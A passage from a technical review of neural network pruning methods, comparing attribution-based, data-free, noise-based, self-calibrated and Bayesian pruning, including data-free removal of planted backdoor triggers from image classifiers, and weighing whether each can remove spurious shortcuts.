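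| Reference sample | Shape | Background | Idle unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching scenery only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Misleading scenery only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% matching, as in training | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 50% matching | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

Pruning with the training mixture removes the idle unit first, then the shape unit, and keeps the background unit. Pruning with a balanced sample removes the background unit before the shape unit, but building such a sample requires bias labels.

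Saturation doesn't affect LRP the way it affects gradients. The unit that supplies the whole margin of 7 receives all the relevance, no matter how flat the loss is at that point.

### Pruning image classifiers by relevance

Yeom and colleagues first compared scores on three small networks, each with 3,000 hidden neurons, that classify points in a plane. They deleted 1,000 neurons at once, using five reference points per class. The intact networks had accuracies of 99.9%, 100% and 95.0% on the training points. After pruning by LRP, accuracy was 99.9%, 99.9% and 91.9%. After pruning by the first-order Taylor score, it was 84.7%, 87.2% and 77.3%. Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights, which needs no reference points, gave 99.6%, 97.1% and 91.0%.

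Pruning by LRP and pruning by weight size worked almost equally well, even though they removed mostly different neurons. Their sets of 250 lowest-ranked neurons overlapped by less than 10%, about as much as expected by chance. So a network this oversized has no single set of idle neurons. The Taylor score was unstable. With a new reference sample of ten points per class, only about half of its 250 highest-ranked neurons stayed the same, compared with over 90% for LRP.

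In large classifiers, retraining narrowed the accuracy gap between pruning with LRP and pruning with the Taylor score. A VGG-16 that recognises 15 kinds of scene had an accuracy of 88.6% before pruning. Removing 55% of its filters, in steps of 5% with retraining after each, lowered this to 84.0% with LRP and 83.0% with the Taylor score. For ResNet-50, another image classifier, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.4% with LRP and 80.3% with the Taylor score.

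Without retraining, the differences were much larger. Yeom and colleagues took networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, kept the outputs for three randomly chosen classes, and pruned using ten training images per class. LRP's lead over the Taylor score reached 9.6 percentage points for VGG-16, 51.8 for ResNet-50 and 61.8 for the smaller ResNet-18.

Hatefi and colleagues repeated the three-class test, again with ten reference pictures per class, but searched for the version of LRP that pruned best. They included ViT-B-16, a transformer for images. The table gives the highest percentage of units they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy, with a margin of about 3 points:

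| Network and units | Tuned LRP | Yeom's version | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| ViT-B-16, neurons | 57 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 66 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

For attention heads, two of the three attribution scores did worse than deleting heads at random. The version of LRP that produces accurate heat maps for this transformer was not the best one for pruning it, so a method that explains images well may not score units well. The tuning used accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which counts as new information.

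The percentages are also high largely because the task was narrow. When the networks still had to tell all 1,000 classes apart, ResNet-18 and a variant of VGG-16 could lose only a couple of per cent of their parameters before accuracy dropped noticeably, and ViT-B-16 could lose about 20% of its units. Many of the filters that the three-class test removed from ResNet-18 were therefore used for the other 997 classes.

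### Pruning language models

In language models, scores that use no gradients do about as well. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, compared LRP with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it receives. Both scores used 128 passages of general web text, each 2,048 tokens long. The researchers deleted half the weights in every row of the models' weight matrices and did not retrain. Average accuracy on a range of tasks, in per cent, was:

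| Model | Intact | Weight size | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 48.7 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 59.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.9 | 38.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |

Weight size had worked well on the toy networks but was the worst guide here. Pruning by weight size raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.1 to 206.8, while the other two scores kept it below 10. A large weight contributes almost nothing if its input is always near zero, and only the scores that use activations take this into account. LRP overtook Wanda when it was given more text. With either score, deleting 60% of the weights severely damaged the model.

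LRP had a clearer advantage when the aim was to keep a single ability. The researchers used 128 sentences of the "Mary and John" type to find the weights that the small OPT model with 125 million parameters needs for indirect object identification. With LRP or Wanda, they could delete far more weights before the model lost the ability than with plain gradients, and they could delete the most with LRP.

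Some methods use attribution only to narrow the search. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* starts with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation for its value on another input. The estimate is fast but not faithful to the full model, so the framework uses it to pick a promising part of the network, then prunes that part directly with a slower method. The combination was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms, and the result was no less faithful.

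Ablation itself can be practical for attention heads because there are few of them. ViT-B-16 has 144 heads, compared with 46,080 neurons. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* masks each head of a language model on a small set of reasoning problems, measures the damage, and uses the result to decide which of the head's weights to delete.

### Scoring an unwanted output

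All these experiments delete low-scoring units to preserve behaviour, so they leave working shortcuts, which score high, in place. Hatefi and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a corgi sitting next to a cat. As they pruned the network for recognising corgis, its response to the cat faded before its response to the dog. The cat had counted against the answer "corgi", so this does not show that the pruning removes spurious backgrounds. A shortcut would have counted in favour of the answer, so its units would have scored high and been kept.

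Changing behaviour takes the opposite procedure, which is to score units for the unwanted output and delete the high scorers. In the bird classifier, one would start the backward pass from the wrong answer, on photographs where the scenery is misleading. For a waterbird on land, the answer "landbird" comes entirely from the background, which receives a relevance of 1, while the shape receives 0. Some units matter for good and bad answers alike, so the correction that Hatefi and colleagues propose for language models subtracts one score from the other:

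difference = relevance on general examples − relevance on unwanted behaviour

Deletion then starts with the lowest difference. With the training mixture as the general sample, the background scores 0.57 − 1 = −0.43, the idle unit 0 and the shape 0.43 − 0 = 0.43, so the background is now deleted first and the shape last. This reversal depends on having a set of photographs that the network misclassifies and knowing that it misclassifies them.

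The researchers tested this on toxic language from the OPT model. They used 93 prompts whose continuations scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic toxicity rating as examples of the unwanted behaviour, and 128 passages of web text as general examples. Deleting 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the layers concerned, significantly lowered the average toxicity of the continuations and left perplexity on Wikipedia text unchanged. In a second test, they used 53 prompts that made the model repeat itself. Deleting about 7,000 individual weights, or 0.03%, reduced repetition with little loss of performance. Results varied from prompt to prompt, and heavier pruning damaged the model generally.

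This is evidence that high-scoring units can be responsible for an unwanted behaviour and little else. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is gone, because the prompt-by-prompt results come from the same prompts used to select the neurons. The method also relies on new information, namely the toxicity ratings. For a shortcut, the equivalent would be a collection of examples on which the shortcut causes the network to make errors.

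### Networks trained on noisy inputs

Fitted noise is a different problem because the corrupted training examples may be unknown. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, used attribution to sort the examples. They added noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and trained a ResNet-18, which classified 69.4% of the test pictures correctly. For every training picture, they computed the size of a × g for each neuron in one layer. They then clustered the pictures into two groups by these values and treated one group as clean and the other as noisy.

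To choose which neurons to delete, the researchers fitted a separate linear regression that predicted a picture's group from the layer's activations. They deleted the 15% of neurons with the largest coefficients, and accuracy fell to 24.2%. They then retrained the pruned network on the pictures they had classed as clean, and accuracy rose to 80.2%. A network trained from scratch on the same pictures reached 73.0%.

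Jin and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that they precisely targeted the neurons most affected by noise. It could equally mean that they deleted useful neurons, because their ranking ignores the sign of the coefficient. A neuron that responds mainly to clean pictures can therefore rank as high as one that responds mainly to noisy ones.

The choice of which neurons to remove also made little difference. Four simpler rules, which compare a neuron's activity on the two groups of pictures, gave accuracies between 41.4% and 54.8% after pruning and between 78.5% and 79.9% after retraining. With a quarter of the training data, two of these rules did better than the regression. The comparison doesn't include a network retrained on the clean pictures without pruning, so the gain may come entirely from sorting the data and training for longer.

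## What can be pruned from the weights alone, or with noise and generated inputs?

Ablation and most attribution scores need a reference sample of real inputs. A hospital that has bought a diagnostic network without its training data may not have one. It can still inspect the weights, feed the network noise or use it to generate inputs.

### Magnitude pruning

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no inputs and hardly any computation. In the three-term bird classifier, it deletes the idle unit's weight of 0 first, then the shape weight of 2, and finally the background weight of 3.

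Weight size was a poor guide for Llama-3-8B because it doesn't account for the inputs. A network can also compute the same function with large or small weights. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose one unit has an incoming weight of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10, and another has 1 and 1. Both pass on a positive input unchanged, but magnitude pruning deletes the 0.1 first, which cuts off half of the signal.

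### Merging duplicate units

Duplicate units are also visible in the weights. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, start from two units in the same layer with identical incoming weights and biases. These units have the same activation h on every possible input. If their outgoing weights are 0.7 and 0.3, then

0.7 × h + 0.3 × h = 1.0 × h

so one can delete the second unit, raise the first one's outgoing weight to 1.0, and leave the output exactly as it was. Deleting the second unit without moving its weight would cost the next layer 30% of the signal.

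Unlike ablating the duplicates one at a time, merging them keeps their combined contribution for every input, not only those in a reference sample.

Real networks seldom contain exact duplicates, so Srinivas and Babu extend the rule to similar units. The cost of deleting unit j and moving its outgoing weight to unit i is

s_ij = a_j² × ‖W_i − W_j‖²

where a_j is the outgoing weight of j, and W_i and W_j are the lists of incoming weights. The reasoning has three steps:

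1. The merger changes the output by a_j times the difference between the two activations.
2. For ReLU and similar units, that difference is never larger than the difference between the two weighted input sums.
3. The difference between the sums is at most ‖W_i − W_j‖ times the size of the input.

The squared error is therefore at most s_ij times the squared size of the input. The input size is the same for every pair, so one can rank the pairs by s_ij without any data. s_ij is small if the two units are alike or if the deleted one has a small outgoing weight, so the formula also covers a form of magnitude pruning.

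Srinivas and Babu tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits with 500 neurons in its largest layer and an accuracy of 99.06%. They did not retrain it. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Neurons removed | Merging | Smallest weights | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 97.81 |
| 400 | 98.47 | 97.60 | 92.07 |
| 440 | 97.99 | 94.32 | 89.25 |
| 470 | 94.18 | 62.06 | 69.82 |

In a separate test on a small spam filter, the method failed completely when it deleted units without moving their outgoing weights. When it moved those weights, it could remove more units than Optimal Brain Damage or Optimal Brain Surgeon. It ran in under 0.1 seconds, while the other two took seven minutes and over five hours, respectively.

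The method does not fully settle how many units to remove. For the digit classifier, the most common value of s_ij gave a sensible stopping point of 440 neurons. For a version of AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, Srinivas and Babu ranked the units without data but used validation images to choose among several fractions of the suggested number. They removed 21.3 million of the network's 60.9 million weights, and accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

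*Unified Data-Free Compression* (2023) lists only this method and Neuron Merging, which extends it to convolutional layers, as needing neither data nor retraining. *RED++* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2021) also uses only the trained weights. It looks for repeated values among them and removes the calculations they make redundant.

Two units with dissimilar weights can also be active together, because the features they detect tend to occur together. *NoiseOut* (Babaeizadeh, Smaragdis and Campbell, 2016) merges units whose activations are highly correlated on the training data. It does this during training, and adds outputs with random targets to make the units more correlated. In one digit classifier, this reduced a layer of 512 units to three with no rise in error.

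Such a rule could be risky in a biased network. If shape and background agree in 95% of the bird photographs, their activations have a correlation of 0.9. Merging them would turn the score into roughly 5 × shape, which repairs the classifier, or 5 × background, which ruins it. Correlation is symmetric, so it can't be used to choose which of the two to keep. Srinivas and Babu's rule would not treat the two as duplicates as long as their incoming weights differ.

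### SynFlow and layer collapse

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, score a weight by the strength of all the paths that run through it. The strength of a path is the product of the absolute values of its weights. Their SynFlow score is

score of w = |w| × (strength of all paths from the input to w) × (strength of all paths from w to the output)

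To compute the score, one replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and multiplies each weight by the gradient of the summed output. In the ReLU example, the path through 0.1 and 10 has the same strength as the path through 1 and 1, so all four weights get the same score and the 0.1 is no longer pruned first.

The method was designed to prevent layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be pruned. No signal can then pass through the network. Tanaka and colleagues prove that a broad class of gradient-based scores adds up to the same total in every layer of a simple network, so weights in larger layers have lower scores on average.

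For example, suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 10, and the scores in each add up to 1, so the average scores are 0.001 and 0.1. If the scores are fairly even within each layer, deleting the 1,000 lowest-scoring weights at once removes the entire large layer. Deleting only 900 and then recalculating the scores gives the 100 weights left in the large layer the same total as the 10 in the small one, so their average rises from a hundredth to a tenth of the small layer's average. SynFlow prunes and recalculates about 100 times. Tanaka and colleagues prove that a method with positive scores of this kind avoids layer collapse whenever it is avoidable, provided that each round removes less than a whole layer's total score.

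Across 12 combinations of networks and image datasets, SynFlow did better than competing methods when fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. But these networks had random initial weights and were trained only after pruning. The results show that SynFlow leaves a network that can still learn, but they are weak evidence about which parts of a trained network are idle. In a trained bird classifier, SynFlow would give a high score to a strong path from the scenery to the answer.

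### Noise-prune

In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another, so a signal can travel between two units by many routes. Even a strong connection may be redundant if there are enough detours. Moore and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, look for such connections by feeding independent noise into every unit and measuring how the units fluctuate together. Their rule, noise-prune, keeps the connection between units i and j with probability

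p = K × |w| × (C_ii + C_jj − 2C_ij) if the weight w is positive

p = K × |w| × (C_ii + C_jj + 2C_ij) if w is negative

where C_ii and C_jj are the variances of the two activations, C_ij is their covariance, and K sets how many connections remain. Probabilities above 1 count as 1. The rule divides the weight of every connection it keeps by p, so the average weight over many random prunings is p × w/p = w, the same as before.

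For a positive weight of 0.5, with variances of 1 and K = 1, a covariance of 0.9 gives the connection only a 0.1 probability of being kept, because the units already move together. If it is kept, its weight rises to 5. With a covariance of 0.1, the probability is 0.9 and the weight of a kept connection rises only to 0.56.

The random choice helps when many connections do the same job. If 100 interchangeable connections each have a weight of 0.01, a fixed threshold would delete all of them or none. With a keeping probability of 0.1, random pruning keeps about ten and raises their weights to 0.1 each, so the total is still about 1.

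Moore and Chaudhuri prove that the rule approximately preserves a network's spectrum, the set of eigenvalues that determines how quickly each pattern of activity fades. The proof covers linear networks that are symmetric, meaning that each connection has the same weight in both directions, and diagonally dominant, meaning that each unit's activity decays at a rate at least equal to the summed size of its connections. It runs as follows:

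1. Write the network's matrix as a sum of small matrices, one for each connection.
2. Keep each small matrix with probability p and divide it by p, so that the expected sum equals the original.
3. Use a known limit on how far a sum of random matrices strays from its average. The limit is tightest if p is proportional to a quantity that depends on the inverse of the network's matrix.
4. Show that the covariance under noise is proportional to this inverse, so that each pair of units supplies exactly the quantity needed.

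With N units, about 4 × N × log N / ε² connections are enough to keep every eigenvalue within a fraction ε of its original value, with high probability. For 10,000 units and ε = 0.5, that is about 1.5 million of the 50 million possible connections, or 3%. The proof also adjusts each unit's decay rate to offset the change in its total input. The result also holds for rectified-linear networks, in which units respond only to positive total input, if the probabilities come from the corresponding linear network.

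Trained networks are rarely symmetric or diagonally dominant, so Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested the rule on 24 networks with 512 units each, trained on eight tasks involving memory, timing and context. They pruned each network once, without retraining. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the intact network's accuracy. Guessing would give about 10%.

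| Connections removed | Noise-prune | Noise-prune with a cap | Optimal Brain Surgeon | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94 | 96 | 93 | 75 |
| 60% | 83 | 89 | 72 | 42 |
| 70% | 60 | 69 | 38 | 19 |
| 80% | 38 | 42 | 14 | 9 |

The cap limits how much a surviving connection can grow. Without it, a few connections grew several hundredfold, which can make a network unstable. Senthil and Chaudhuri set the cap at 3.7 after comparing task accuracy at different values, so the capped version uses task data, although a wide range of caps worked. The comparison with Optimal Brain Surgeon also somewhat favors noise-prune, because they applied an adapted version of Optimal Brain Surgeon in a single pass, without recalculating the Hessian after each deletion.

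The rule does not need task inputs to estimate the covariances. With 60% of connections removed, noise alone preserved 82.4% of the accuracy, compared with 82.7% for noise plus task inputs and 61.9% for task inputs alone. The researchers used task inputs to set the noise strength, but varying that strength barely changed which half of the connections had the highest probabilities.

But the noise measurements may matter less than the random choice of connections. Senthil and Chaudhuri also tested a version that set p in proportion to the weight alone and still divided each surviving weight by p. Averaged over all pruning levels, this version preserved 85.6% of the accuracy, compared with 86.2% for noise-prune and 68.9% for ordinary magnitude pruning. So most of the gain over magnitude pruning came from choosing connections at random and strengthening the survivors, which requires only the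 weights. When each version used its best cap, however, noise-prune led the weight-only version by 2.7 points.

Moore and Chaudhuri designed noise-prune to preserve whatever dynamics a network already has, and suggest that the brain could run such a rule during sleep. In Senthil and Chaudhuri's simulations, pruning never improved overall task performance. If a shortcut is spread over 100 weak connections, noise-prune will tend to replace them with a few strong ones that have the same total effect.

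### Images made from stored statistics

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which record the mean and variance of each channel's activation during training. One can adjust a random image until the channel statistics it produces match the recorded ones. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) traces this approach to two 2020 papers that used it for quantisation, which compresses a network by storing its weights less precisely. Those papers do not measure how well the images work for pruning.

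Such images are unlikely to expose a shortcut. A mean and a variance measure how active a background channel was, but not whether the background matched the bird. Both statistics also come from the training data, where the shortcut nearly always worked.

### Text generated by the model itself

Language models do not have batch normalisation layers, but they can generate text. Pruning methods for these models usually measure activations on a small reference sample called calibration text. Developers often keep the training data secret, so engineers take the sample from public web text such as C4, a large filtered collection.

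Williams and colleagues had each model generate its own calibration text instead. They gave it only the marker that opens a document and sampled one token after another, until they had 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. Then they pruned the model with SparseGPT, an approximate version of Optimal Brain Surgeon for large models, which removed two of every four weights. The table gives average accuracy on a range of language tasks, in per cent:

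| Model | Intact | C4 | Self-generated | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 60.7 | 49.7 | 50.8 | 43.4 |
| Phi-2 | 65.8 | 54.3 | 56.4 | 50.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 57.4 | 52.8 | 52.7 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4 | 57.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 47.3 |

Compared with C4, self-generated text lowered accuracy by at most one point and sometimes raised it, by up to 2.1 points. Random tokens lowered it by 4.2 to 7.5 points, so the reference sample has to resemble language. Pruning itself lowered accuracy by 4.6 to 13 points even with C4, a much larger effect than the choice between real and generated text.

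Pruning with self-generated text can also take fewer passages. For Phi-2, 16 generated passages gave 54.5%, about the same as 128 passages from C4. Williams and colleagues did use a little outside information for Gemma, Mistral and Llama. Because these models were trained on several languages, they restricted the first word to a list of common English words.

A model's output may not suit the use people have for the model. In *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024), a similar procedure often generated program code, which may be a poor guide for pruning when the aim is to preserve performance on ordinary English.

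The difference matters more for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Think Before You Prune* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. The pruned model solved 24.2% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when calibrated on ordinary pre-training text, and 36.7% when calibrated on its own reasoning. On PhD-level science questions, the scores were 26.6% and 35.1%, although the calibration problems were all mathematical. Calibrating on solutions written by people gave 24.4% on the science questions. The gain over human-written solutions disappeared when the researchers cut the reasoning out of the generated responses and left the final solutions.

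These samples still depend on outside data, because the model was responding to mathematics problems written by people. The researchers also used the known answers to select correct responses, but this made little difference. Average accuracy on three difficult benchmarks was 41.3% with correct responses and 40.6% with incorrect ones.

Results at one level of pruning may not carry over to another. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that models calibrated on C4 lost most of their coding ability when 60% of the weights were removed, a loss that an average over many tasks can hide. In an earlier analysis at moderate pruning levels, C4 had been competitive for coding.

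When the goal is to remove a shortcut, self-generated text has the opposite problem to random tokens, because it represents the model's behaviour too faithfully. SparseGPT selects and adjusts weights so that each layer's output on the calibration text changes as little as possible. If a model tends to associate an identity with toxicity and its text reflects this, the procedure will tend to preserve the weights responsible. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that generated text may contain biased or harmful material, but note that the original model must already have encoded it.

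### Hidden triggers

Researchers have found and removed one unwanted feature, the backdoor, using only the weights. A backdoor is a secret trigger that an attacker plants during training, for example by adding a small pattern to some of the pictures and changing their labels to a class they choose. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures correctly but assigns almost any picture with the pattern to that class.

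Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, reason that a small trigger can change the network's answer only if some channels amplify it strongly. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the largest possible ratio between a change in its activation and the change in the picture that causes it. The exact value is hard to compute, but it cannot exceed

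(stretch of the channel's own weights) × (stretch of layer 1) × (stretch of layer 2) × … up to the layer below

where "stretch" is the largest factor by which a set of weights can lengthen its input, known as the spectral norm. All channels in a layer share the factors for the lower layers, so one only has to compare the stretch of their own weights.

Channel Lipschitz pruning deletes every channel whose stretch exceeds

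mean of the layer + u × standard deviation of the layer

With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, for instance, the method deletes channels whose Lipschitz bound is above 1.6. Zheng and colleagues first checked the idea on a network with a known trigger, and found that the channels that reacted most to the trigger usually had abnormally high bounds.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average success rate from 98.7% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 94.0% to 93.4%. Retraining the networks on 500 clean pictures left the average success rate at 36.1%. On a harder dataset with more classes, pruning reduced the success rate from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The calculation took about three seconds on an ordinary processor.

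The threshold u is a weak point. The researchers used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for the harder set, and found that about 9 worked best for VGG-16. They generally recommend a value between 3 and 4, but someone who does not know the trigger cannot check whether the chosen value has removed it.

An ordinary shortcut doesn't need to be amplified in this way. The triggers on CIFAR-10 included a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in a picture of 32 × 32. Suppose each affected pixel changes by 1. The distance between two pictures is usually measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, so the 9-pixel trigger moves the picture by 3, and a change of scenery that affects 800 pixels moves it by about 28. Raising a channel's activation by 6 then requires a gain of 2 for the trigger, 0.42 for a bird that covers 200 pixels, and only 0.21 for the scenery. Under these assumptions, the bird channel would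 look more suspicious than the background channel.

The rule would also fail to remove a shortcut spread over many channels, because with u = 3 it can never delete more than a tenth of a layer's channels. In any list of numbers, at most a tenth can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. A small, sharply defined shortcut, such as a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray, might be more like a trigger, but Zheng and colleagues tested only planted triggers.

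Channel Lipschitz pruning works without data because it assumes that a trigger must affect the weights in a particular way. The other methods make no such assumption about shortcuts. They are designed to preserve the network's function, which in the bird classifier includes the background term, so even if they worked perfectly, a waterbird on land would still score −1.

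## Can a stored posterior take the place of the data?

An ordinary neural network stores each trained weight as a single number, with no record of how precisely the training data determined it. A Bayesian neural network keeps that information by storing a probability distribution for each weight, usually a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. Bayesian model reduction uses these distributions to compare a network with pruned versions of itself without going back to the data.

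### Prior, posterior and evidence

The prior is the distribution over a weight before training, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior(w) = likelihood(w) × prior(w) / evidence

The likelihood is the probability of the training labels if the weight equals w. The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

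log evidence = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy here means the average log-likelihood under the posterior, not the percentage of correct answers. Complexity measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. A weight is worth keeping only if it adds more accuracy than complexity.

Pruning a weight amounts to replacing its prior with one that allows only zero. Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, derive the effect of changing a prior in three steps:

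1. Write Bayes' rule once for the full network and once for the pruned one. The likelihood is the same function in both.
2. Divide one equation by the other. The likelihood, which is the only term that requires the data, cancels.
3. Use the fact that the new posterior must add up to 1. This leaves

new evidence / old evidence = average over the old posterior of [new prior(w) / old prior(w)]

If the new prior allows only zero, the right-hand side becomes the old posterior's density at zero divided by the old prior's density at zero. The evidence therefore favours deletion if training made zero more plausible than it was before. For a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and a posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, the gain in log evidence is

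gain = ln(σ/s) − m²/(2s²)

With σ = 1, the rule gives these results:

| Mean m | Standard deviation s | Complexity saved | Accuracy lost | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.01 | +1.80 | Prune |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 4.05 | −2.20 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 3.42 | 12.01 | −8.59 | Keep |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.09 | +0.70 | Prune |

Deleting the first weight makes the training labels about six times as probable, while deleting the second makes them one-ninth as probable. In the last two rows, unlike magnitude pruning, the rule keeps the smaller weight and deletes the larger one.

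A weight's standard deviation s shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples that inform the weight. A weight of 0.3 with s = 0.3 is therefore informed by about a ninth as many examples as one with s = 0.1. The rule can detect some fitted noise because a weight fitted to a coincidence in a few training examples tends to have a wide posterior.

If we read 1/s² as the curvature of the loss, the second term of the formula is the Optimal Brain Damage score. The first term adds a natural stopping point, but that point depends on the prior. Widening the prior to σ = 10 hardly changes the posterior but raises every gain by 2.3, so the rule also deletes the second weight.

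Friston, Parr and Zeidman tried the method on a simulated regression with 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the outcome. They fitted the full model once and then scored thousands of smaller ones within seconds. The method removed all ten irrelevant inputs, but because it tests whether the data require a term, it can also remove a real cause. Here it removed one real input whose effect was too small to detect in the noise. In a second simulation, it recovered the connections between eight interacting nodes, except for one real connection into a node whose activity another input could already explain.

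### The simulation of sleep

Friston, Parr and Zeidman liken model reduction to sleep, in which the brain removes some of its synaptic connections. They argue that simplifying a model offline helps it generalise and makes later learning more efficient.

Their evidence is a simulated agent that sees three coloured circles, chooses a colour and is told whether it was right. The correct answer follows a hidden rule, such as "if the top circle is red, the colour on the left is correct". *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains that the simulation emulates sleep by simplifying the agent's model at the end of each trial. Agents whose models were simplified learned the task more efficiently, although the 2018 review gives no figures.

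The agent, which is not a neural network, keeps counts of which situations led to which outcomes, and these counts are enough to compute the evidence. If a choice has been correct five times out of five, that run has probability 1/6 under a model in which every success rate is equally likely beforehand, and probability 1 under a simpler model in which the choice is always correct. The simpler model's log evidence is therefore higher by ln 6, or about 1.8.

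The researchers also restricted the agent to a particular class of rules. Once the agent settles on one of these rules, it can respond to combinations of colours it has never seen, which probably explains much of the improvement in generalisation. The restriction is an outside assumption about the task, and nobody has a comparable list of valid rules for telling birds apart in photographs.

A successor paper, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), makes the dependence on this list explicit by giving the agent 81 candidate rules and letting it choose observations that would distinguish between them. The agent adopted a rule once the odds in favour of that rule passed about 9 million to one. It most often found the right rule after about 14 trials, and it adopted a wrong one in one of 64 games. But it collected new data throughout, so the result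 provides little evidence about offline repair.

*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) applies reduction to another count-based model, which learned by interacting with a physical system. Reduction removed redundant hidden states without retraining the model for each candidate.

### Errors from approximate posteriors

The exact posterior of a neural network is too hard to compute, so researchers usually fit an approximation that treats every weight as independent of the others. This approximation can be badly wrong for weights that perform the same function.

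In an example where ten units carry the same signal, the data determine the sum of their weights, which is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but not how that sum is divided among them. If each weight has a prior with σ = 1, the best independent approximation gives each a mean and a standard deviation of about 0.1, as in the first row of the table. The rule then deletes all ten units, for a predicted total gain of 18 in log evidence. Under the exact posterior, deleting them lowers the log evidence by about 46, because it removes the whole signal.

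With two such units, the approximation errs in the other direction. Each weight is about 0.5, and the predicted gain from deleting one is −10, so the rule keeps both, even though the exact posterior slightly favours deleting one.

Beckers, van Erp and colleagues (2022) measured the error in such predictions in *Principled Pruning of Bayesian Neural Networks through Variational Free Energy Minimization*. They trained small networks on eight regression datasets and three artificial signals, using three training methods for each, which gave 33 cases. They measured free energy, an upper bound on the negative log evidence, so lower values are better. They then deleted, in a single pass, every weight whose removal was predicted to lower the free energy. This lowered it in 31 of the 33 cases.

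In the other two cases the free energy rose. Pruning removed 89% of the weights from one network that predicted a sine wave, and raised its free energy from −1,081 to 39,579. The researchers then alternated pruning with retraining until no more weights qualified, which removed 93% of the weights and lowered the free energy to −1,221. Alternating did better than a single pass in all 33 cases, but every round of retraining uses the training data.

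The approximation can also create idle units. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units to predict Boston house prices. By the end of training, 39 of the units had an outgoing weight close to zero, and the network's fit to the training data had worsened.

The complexity term causes this. Once a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the output, so they return to the prior and add no complexity. The house-price data have 13 inputs, so setting one outgoing weight to zero removes the complexity penalty on 13 incoming weights. Trippe and Turner saw the same effect when they generated data from a 50-unit network and started training at its true weights.

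A Bayesian neural network may therefore be easy to prune partly because of how its posterior was approximated. Trippe and Turner suggest that this helps explain an earlier result, in which removing 98% of a digit classifier's weights raised its error only from 1.24% to 1.39%.

### Image classifiers

In *Bayesian sparsification for deep neural networks with Bayesian model reduction*, Marković, Friston and Kiebel (2023) applied the one-weight rule to larger networks. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to test a plain network with five hidden layers, the small convolutional network LeNet-5, an MLP-Mixer and a vision transformer.

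Their version adjusts the threshold for each layer according to the fraction of its weights that look worth keeping. In a layer where the method keeps one weight in ten, the threshold is about −2.2 instead of 0, so the weight of 0.3 with s = 0.1 becomes borderline.

The pruned networks were about as accurate as the unpruned ones, and in most cases their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The researchers plot the share of weights removed but give no figures. They describe it as substantial everywhere except in LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST, which had few weights to begin with. They also alternated pruning with training on the original data, over fifty rounds.

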